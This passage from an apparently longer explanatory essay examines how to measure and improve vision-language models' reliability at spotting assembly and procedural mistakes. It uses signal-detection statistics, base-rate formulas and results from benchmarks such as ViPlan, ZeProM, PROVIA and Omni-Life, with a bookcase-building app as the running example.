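A value of *c* measured with one prompt may not hold for another. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this with text models. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had pushed the answers to an extreme, attempts to shift the bias produced a reliable change in *c* every time and in *d*′ three times. The study concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. So a *c* measured with "Is this right?" shouldn't be assumed to apply to "Find the mistake". Telling a model the base rate may not correct its threshold, since some models in the study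 adjusted too little and others too much.

*d*′ and *c* can't be calculated directly from rates of 0% or 100%, because *z* is infinite there. The usual correction, which the animal study applies, replaces a rate of *x* answers out of *n* with (*x* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures and 28 of 30 successes, which gives a corrected *d*′ of 0.74 and a *c* of −1.77. If it had missed a single failure, *d*′ would have been 0.26. The 60 attempts are therefore enough to show a strong bias, but too few to give a clear estimate of sensitivity.

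The other problem is that the formulas assume bell curves of equal width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that assumption on three text models judging facts. If the widths are equal, plotting *z*(hit rate) against *z*(false-alarm rate) at different thresholds gives a line with a slope of 1. For the models trained to follow instructions, the slope was between 0.52 and 0.63. If the bookcase model had a slope of 0.6, the threshold that made its two error rates equal would let it judge 78% of both the correct and the incorrect setups correctly, not 83%, and balanced accuracy would barely improve. To find the slope, researchers need more than a single pair of rates; they need a graded answer from the model, such as a probability that the setup is wrong.

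### Naming the right mistake

A model can correctly reject an incorrectly assembled bookcase but name the wrong fault. Suppose it rejects 60 of 100 such bookcases but names the real fault in only 45. The builders of the other 15 rejected bookcases would learn that something is wrong but look in the wrong place. A benchmark that scores only verdicts, such as *FailBench*, would count all 60 rejections as correct.

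Scoring named faults takes more rules. If a photo has two faults, a model that finds one should get partial credit, and a model that lists every visible part as suspicious shouldn't get full marks for including the faulty ones. One solution is to compute precision and recall over the faults. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) scores scene descriptions in a similar way, by comparing the facts a model lists with the true set. For furniture, the scorer must also decide whether "the left panel looks wrong" matches "the left panel is back to front". I would count it as finding the part but not the fault, and report the two results separately.

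### Pairs and reworded questions

If a minimal pair earns credit only when both answers are right, the bookcase model would score between 55% and 60%, depending on how its errors fall across the pairs. If the two answers in a pair were independent, the results would be:

| | Wrong photo rejected | Wrong photo accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct photo accepted** | 57% | 38% |
| **Correct photo rejected** | 3% | 2% |

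The pair score is 57%, but the other outcomes are worth reporting too. In 38% of pairs, the model approves both photos, so it either misses the difference or doesn't treat it as a fault. In 2%, it approves the faulty photo and rejects the correct one, possibly because it detected the difference but misinterpreted the manual.

A consistency score measures how often a model gives the same verdict when someone rewords the question. A high score alone doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because a model that always outputs "correct" is perfectly consistent. A better score counts a question as passed only if the verdict is right under every wording.

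A model's answers can change even when the question isn't reworded. Kim and colleagues ran their portrait test six times, changing the four labelled examples shown to each model first. On average, 26% of the images got a different answer at least once. They also repeated identical prompts with some of the models. Between two runs, 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed with new examples and 1.5% changed with an identical prompt. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 11.4% and 9.1%, so most of its changes were probably noise. A test of rewording also needs repeated identical prompts as a control, and its results should include the number of runs, because more runs give each answer more chances to change.

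A model's overall score can stay steady while its individual answers change. Gemma-4-31B's balanced accuracy varied by less than a point across the sets of examples, but 29% of its answers changed at least once. These changes mostly cancelled out in the score, but a builder gets only one of those answers, and it may depend on which examples were used.

### When one task needs many checks

Suppose a model checks ten joints of a correctly built bookcase separately and is right about each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has a 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, chance of getting all ten right. About 40% of people who build the bookcase correctly would therefore get at least one false alarm.

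Suppose one of the ten joints is wrong, and the model catches it 60% of the time. The other nine checks produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. The model therefore rejects 75% of such bookcases but reports the actual fault in only 60%. Extra checks can make a model look better at catching mistakes simply by giving it more chances to raise false alarms.

Errors are not independent when they share a cause. A blurred photo can spoil several checks at once, and so can a manual that the model reads upside down. The model would get all ten checks on the correct bookcase right 95% of the time if its errors always occurred together, but only 50% of the time if they never did. The 60% figure, which assumes independent errors, lies between these extremes.

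Different models also tend to fail on the same material. Navasardyan and colleagues found 59 robot attempts that 11 models all misjudged. If the models' errors were independent, their individual error rates would imply fewer than one such attempt. Some recordings are probably hard for every model, and a few may have the wrong label.

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured how small errors affect a whole task. In one part of the benchmark, a planning program rearranges coloured blocks stacked in columns. The planner has no access to the image, so a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the red block is at the top of its column. The planner uses the answers to choose a series of moves. Before each move, the model checks that the move is possible, and afterwards it checks that the move had the expected effect. When an answer conflicts with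 the plan, the model goes through all the questions again and the planner makes a new plan.

GPT-4.1's results on 25 tasks at each level were:

| Difficulty | Answers right | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 99% | 76% |
| Hard | 98% | 48% |

A hard task has six blocks and four columns, which makes 84 facts to establish at the start. GPT-4.1 made no errors on the 24 about the order of the columns. It was right 95% of the time about which blocks were on top (6 facts), 97% about which column a block was in (24) and 98% about which block sat on which (30). With independent errors, the chance of a perfect start would be roughly

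0.95<sup>6</sup> × 0.97<sup>24</sup> × 0.98<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.19

GPT-4.1 solved 48% of these tasks, far more than 19%. Its errors may have clustered in certain images, leaving others with none. Some errors would also be harmless, such as one about a block that the plan never moves, and the planner had chances to recover from other errors.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on the kind of question that matters most. On the simple tasks, LLaVA-OneVision 72B answered 95% of questions correctly but solved none of the tasks, while Molmo 7B answered 94% correctly and solved 52%. Only a top block can be moved, and LLaVA was right about which blocks were on top only 49% of the time, compared with 77% for Molmo.

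Base rates also affect these scores. A hard task includes 30 statements that one block sits on another, and at most five are true, so answering "no" every time would score at least 83%. DeepSeek-VL2 scored 82%, and Merler and colleagues found that it tends to answer "no".

GPT-4.1 answered about 70% of questions correctly in simulated homes, where the robot could not see many of the objects and terms such as "reachable" were open to interpretation. It solved 16% of the simple tasks and none of the harder ones.

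The system around a model can make up for some of its errors. Azirar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite describe the whole scene in a fixed format, then used a search program to try out moves in a simulator. This solved 76% of the hard block tasks, while the same model solved none with ViPlan's yes-or-no method. They explain that search can recover from some misread facts if the model gets the ones that matter for the goal right. The two methods differ in both how they question the model and how they plan, so the comparison can't show how much each change helped. A builder who asks a model about a single photo doesn't have a search program to make up for its errors.

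### What a benchmark should report

To estimate false confirmations in use, a reader needs the share of correct setups the model accepts, *a*, the share of wrong setups it accepts, *m*, and the base rate where people will use it, *b*:

share of confirmations that are false = *bm* / [*bm* + (1 − *b*)*a*]

A benchmark can report *a* and *m*, which can't be recovered from a single balanced accuracy. The benchmark should also publish the number of photos behind each rate and count "cannot tell" answers separately. If a model approves 40 of 100 wrong setups, the 95% confidence interval for *m* is about 31% to 50%, but if it approves 8 of 20, the interval widens to about 22% to 61%.

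The results should also be broken down by type of mistake. Suppose half of the wrong photos in a test show a missing part, which the model rejects 90% of the time, and half show a reversed part, which it rejects 30% of the time. Overall, it rejects 60% of the wrong photos. If 80% of the mistakes builders make are reversed parts and the rest are missing parts, it will reject only 42%. If 10% of all photos are wrong, the share of the model's confirmations that are false then rises from 4.5% to 6.4%.

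Scores also vary with the type of photo. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy on *FailBench* ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across sources, so rates from one kind of photo may not apply to another. The benchmark's documentation should include the exact prompt, the reference and tools the model received, and how the mistakes were produced.

No benchmark can supply the base rate for an app's users, who may ask mainly when they already suspect a problem. The app's developer could have people check a random sample of real photos. If *a* and *m* hold for those users, the developer can also estimate *b* from *q*, the share of photos the model rejects:

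*b* = (*q* − (1 − *a*)) / (*a* − *m*)

If the bookcase model rejected 16% of users' photos, the estimated base rate would be (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 20%. About 9.5% of its confirmations would then be false.

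## What makes the checks more reliable?

A remedy can reduce false confirmations by lowering the threshold for reporting a mistake, but this also produces more false alarms. A drop in one error rate is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works unless the other rate is also known. Few studies report both rates, but some publish enough figures to calculate them.

### Asking narrower questions

The self-questioning method of Storks and colleagues breaks the question "Did I do this right?" into smaller ones. As examples for the model, they wrote three questions for each of 20 procedures. For "Close the fridge", the questions are whether there is a fridge, whether it is open, and whether you can see inside it. If the fridge is closed, the right answer to the last two is "no". Questions like these two should help with a model that tends to say "yes", because a wrong "yes" makes it less likely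 to approve the step.

The model answers each question without access to its earlier questions and answers. When Storks and colleagues included them, a series of similar questions often moved the model from unsure to confidently wrong.

To score how coherent the model's reasons are, the researchers use a separate language model that judges whether one text follows from another. It reads the questions and answers, but not the photo, and estimates the probability *p* that the procedure succeeded. The relevance of a question is how much its answer could change that probability:

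relevance = |*p*(after "no") − *p*(after "yes")|

The informativeness of an answer is how close it brings *p* to 0 or 1:

informativeness = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

Suppose the question is "Does the panel's white edge face the room?", and *p* would be 0.9 after "yes" and 0.1 after "no". The relevance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and either answer has an informativeness of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The answer to "Is the bookcase tall?" would barely change *p*, so that question's relevance would be close to zero.

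The scoring model has no access to the photo, so it gives a false "yes" about the white edge the same score as a true one. In their evaluation, Storks and colleagues make the informativeness negative when the evidence points to the wrong verdict. That requires the ground truth, which a builder doesn't have.

The system also used the scores to choose questions. The model proposed several candidates, some based on the human-written examples, and the system picked the one with the best combined score for relevance and possible informativeness.

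| Model | Asked directly | Writes its own questions | Own questions, with examples and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.2% | 63.5% | 66.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Below 67.8% | 60.7% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 64.6% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 55.4% | Not tested |

*Accuracy on about 2,000 test examples, half of them mistakes, so guessing would score 50%.*

Better questions raised LLaVA's accuracy by seven points, but only when the researchers both ranked the questions by coherence and added examples. Ranking alone gave 61.4% and examples alone gave 61.8%. Coherence may not be the main reason for the gain, because accuracy reached 67.1% when the researchers kept the examples but chose the questions that differed most from earlier ones. Training LLaVA to write more relevant questions raised relevance to 95%, but accuracy reached only 64.2%. Storks and colleagues suspect that the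 questions became too hard. One combined several spatial relations by asking whether the soil was around the seedling with the trowel in the person's hand.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better when asked directly than after questioning themselves. When the researchers tuned GPT-4o's threshold for accuracy, the best rule for direct questions was to report a mistake only if the model rated its likelihood at 98% or higher. After self-questioning, the best threshold was 19%. Self-questioning may therefore have moved GPT-4o from suspecting mistakes too readily to approving too readily. This evidence is weak because most of GPT-4o's estimates were close to 0% or 100%, where the exact threshold matters little.

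The table doesn't show which of the two errors became less common. The mistakes were also more obvious than a backwards panel, since many of the images came from before the action or from a different video, such as one of someone folding paper when the instruction was to fold a cloth. Even so, people judged only 72% of a sample correctly.

A later study, *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026), suggests that self-questioning can make models worse at judging spatial relations, which matter most for assembly. The study used 500 general questions about photos to test a model trained to question itself. The trained model corrected 69 of the original model's wrong answers but got 42 questions wrong that the original had got right. Counting improved, but accuracy on spatial relations fell by 13%. Some of the smaller questions it asked itself only reworded the original question, so they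 added no new information.

Narrower questions also can't help if the model misreads the panel every time. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes this failure from cases where the model extracts the right evidence but doesn't use it in its decision. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses this second problem by training models to write out the relevant facts before they answer, which worked better than ordinary training on the same task.

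### Listing every action before judging it

A model can also split the check into stages within a single answer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) give a model a whole cooking video and a numbered list of the recipe's steps. Their method, ZeProM, uses one existing model with no training on the task. The model splits the video into actions, matches each action to a step, and compares the location, object and tool with the step's wording. It then marks the faulty actions and lists any steps the cook skipped.

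On EgoPER, the model judged actions more accurately when it listed them first. ZeProM, which works this way, judged 84.1% of actions correctly, compared with 79.2% when the model reported mistakes without dividing up the video. The best method trained on labelled videos of the same recipes scored 79.7%. On CaptainCook4D, ZeProM scored up to 69.6%, about three points below the best trained method.

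These percentages make the methods look better than they are because most of the actions are correct. A method that labeled every action as correct would score roughly 77% on EgoPER's official test videos, based on the number of faulty actions in the dataset. Three of the four trained methods scored lower.

Ozsoy and colleagues also report an AUC of 60.8%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher mistake score than a randomly chosen correct action, with ties counting as half. When a model gives only yes-or-no labels, as ZeProM does by default, the AUC equals its balanced accuracy. Combined with the 84% of actions judged correctly, this suggests that ZeProM missed most of the mistakes and raised few false alarms. The inference is rough because one figure may count video frames and the other whole actions.

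Running the model several times with some randomness helped. Each action's mistake score was the share of runs that marked it as faulty. This raised the AUC to 65.5% with five extra runs and 66.9% with ten. Part of the gain comes from having a graded score instead of a yes or no, but a graded score also lets an app's developer choose a threshold. Ozsoy and colleagues found that asking the model to state its confidence instead didn't work well.

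Some errors came from misreading the video, and a list of actions can't fix those. ZeProM misidentified raisins as coffee in one case and a knife as a spoon in another.

### Judging while the work is under way

ZeProM reports its result after the video ends, when a builder may already have fitted six more parts. The system by Feldman and colleagues checks each action soon after it finishes. It starts with five seconds of video and adds five more at a time until it detects a completed action. It then compares the action with the instructions and its record of earlier actions.

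They trained the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do this in two ways. In one version, separate components identify the step, find when it started and ended, and judge how the person carried it out. In the other, the model gives all of this in a single answer. The published precision and recall figures make it possible to work out the counts behind them:

| | Separate components | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
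| Mistakes and corrections found, of 73 | 51 | 55 |
| Slips found, of 19 | 6 | 11 |
| False alarms in 33 videos with no faulty actions | 5 | 8 |

*A finding counts only if its type and timing are right.*

The single answer found more mistakes but also raised more false alarms. The differences in the totals are small enough that they could be due to chance. The gap is larger for slips, the mistakes that defeat the purpose of a step, plausibly because the last component compares the action with the wrong instruction when the first component names the wrong step. When the earlier components were right, the F1 score for slips rose from 37.5% to 54.5%.

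This fits the ZeProM result. Dividing a check into parts can help, but passing the parts between separate components makes an early error more likely to cause a wrong verdict.

The single-answer version raised eight false alarms in the 33 videos of people who made no faulty move. It wrongly flagged only about 2% of the 414 actions in those videos, but it could have interrupted as many as a quarter of the people.

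Training mattered much more than the choice between the two designs. Without it, the model judged 88.7% of actions correctly, slightly less than the 89.5% it would have scored by calling every action correct. It also failed to recognise most of the steps people had performed, so it flagged about twelve steps as missing for each one that was actually missing. After training, the single-answer version judged 97.8% of actions correctly.

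However, 148 of the training and validation videos contained mistakes or corrections, and these came from the same five recipes as the test. The developer of a furniture app is unlikely to have examples of people's mistakes for every product. The test also had only 25 videos with faulty actions, so it can't show how well the training would carry over to other tasks.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

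In *PROVIA*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the trade-off between false alarms and missed mistakes explicit. They set a limit on false alarms per minute of correct work, use separate recordings to choose a threshold that meets it, and then count how many mistakes the system catches.

PROVIA is a small specialised network, not a vision-language model. It keeps one record of what the person has done, including mistakes, and another of how far the procedure has correctly advanced. If someone building a bookcase fits a panel backwards at step 3, the first record includes the panel, while the second stays at step 2. The system can then judge later steps against the bookcase's actual state. When Wen and colleagues disabled the record of past actions, the share of cooking mistakes caught at the strictest limit fell from 15.4% to 11.2%.

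They also tested three rules that ignore the video and use only the timing or position of each step. If a method can't beat these rules, its score isn't evidence that it detects mistakes from the video.

| False alarms allowed per minute | Cooking (CaptainCook4D) | Mixed tasks (HoloAssist) | Toy-car assembly (*IndustReal*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.4% (10.2%) | 3.4% (1.8%) | 9.8% (29.4%) |
| 0.5 | 60.0% (53.2%) | 12.4% (5.8%) | 39.2% (58.8%) |
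| 1.0 | 83.9% (82.6%) | 21.0% (13.9%) | 66.7% (88.2%) |

*Share of mistakes that PROVIA caught, with the best rule that ignores the video in brackets.*

At the strictest limit, which allows up to six false alarms per hour of correct work, PROVIA catches fewer than one in six cooking mistakes. At one false alarm per minute, it catches 84%, but a rule that uses no images of the kitchen catches almost as many. Nearly a third of the cooking steps in the test are mistakes, so frequent alarms will often coincide with one.

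On toy-car assembly, the task closest to furniture, PROVIA did worse than the best of these rules at every limit. That test is too small to support a strong conclusion, since it contains 17 mistakes and the researchers set the thresholds using only four other mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also found a serious flaw in an older way of testing such systems, which cuts each video off at the first mistake. A rule that reports two events at fixed times and labels the second a mistake gets a perfect score without using the video. Methods that use the video had scored about half that. The older test also leaves out everything after the first mistake, and 73% of the mistakes in *Assembly101* come after an earlier one.

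### Assistants that decide when to speak

A live assistant has to notice mistakes without being asked. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 videos of everyday situations, 277 of them computer-generated. The assistant should speak at least once in 290 of the videos and stay silent in the other 110. A response counts only if it contains the right information and starts within a set period. Another language model checks the content against a reference answer.

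| Assistant | Required responses given correctly and on time | Silent videos handled correctly | Other videos handled entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.3% | 91.8% | 53.1% |
| MOSS-VL | 5.8% | 82.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 93.6% | 3.8% |
| JoyAI | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gander | 1.1% | 99.1% | 2.1% |

MOSS-VL had the best result for whole videos among the 12 systems tested, at 4.5%. JoyAI gave the most correct responses, but it also spoke in every video where it should have stayed silent. Gander almost never interrupted or helped.

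In a video of a person assembling a toy car, an assistant called DuplexOmni commented after 0.72 seconds. It should have spoken between 22 and 27 seconds, when the person fitted an arm incorrectly, but it gave no correction. Someone who relies on a live assistant may take its silence as approval, so a missed correction can have the same effect as a false confirmation.

Gemini did much better when asked directly, choosing the right content for the assistant's message in 78% of multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice is an easier test, but the gap suggests that many of its failures came from staying silent. For now, a builder would probably do better to stop and ask the assistant than to wait for a warning.

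Hong and colleagues repeated the task instructions every five seconds. Gemini's share of correct, timely responses rose from 3.4% to 20.5%, but its responses during periods when it should have been silent also rose, from 0.6 to 5.2 per minute. MOSS-VL showed the same pattern, while Qwen3.5 Flash didn't improve. Much of the effect therefore looks like a lower threshold for speaking. Accepting responses up to ten seconds late helped less, with no system gaining more than six percentage points.

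### Reference photos and other simple measures

Someone checking a bookcase can send the model better photos, even if they can't retrain it. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports the most direct test of reference photos, using 20 images of a robot trying to open a tap. Ten show successes, and ten show failures in which the robot's arm is in nearly the same position but hasn't moved the tap. The model judged the images using only a written description as a guide, then again with added photos of the tap before and after a successful attempt. The added photos substantially improved its accuracy.

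The failures are a good test of false confirmation, because a model that looks only at the arm would approve them. But ten failures with one tap are far too few to measure the size of the effect. A test would need about 350 faulty setups with the reference photo and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false confirmations from 40% to 30%. It would need fewer if the same setups appeared in both conditions. The reference photos also showed the same tap in the same scene, whereas a catalogue photo of a bookcase has a different room and camera angle. Khangaonkar and colleagues found that models had great difficulty telling a change of viewpoint from a misplaced object.

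A second angle can supply evidence that the first photo lacks, as it did for size judgments in Zhang and colleagues' test. The effect on false alarms depends on how the model combines the photos. The earlier bookcase model approves 40% of wrong setups and rejects 5% of correct ones. If it judged two photos separately, approved the bookcase only when both passed, and made independent errors, it would approve 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of wrong setups and reject 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup> ≈ 10% of correct ones. That would be a good trade for most builders. But the second photo adds almost nothing if both hide the panel's edge.

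A close-up should also help when the fault is small. But it may remove the context that shows which way up the part is, so sending the full photo as well is safer. Epoch AI let models enlarge its furniture photos, but a score obtained with that tool can't show how much the tool helped.

More reasoning time is a less dependable remedy. It didn't help GPT-5 on Khangaonkar and colleagues' image pairs. Extra time may be more useful when a model can use it to enlarge the photo or reread the manual.

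The closest evidence that neutral wording helps is indirect. Jeung and colleagues showed that harmless rewording can reverse a verdict, and Ma and colleagues showed that models often fail to correct a user's false description. A builder therefore has good reason to leave out "I've fitted the left panel correctly" and ask which way the panel's white edge faces. That question doesn't presume success or a fault, and the builder can compare the answer with the manual. How much it would reduce false confirmations, and whether it would raise false alarms, depends on how well the model can tell which way the edge faces.
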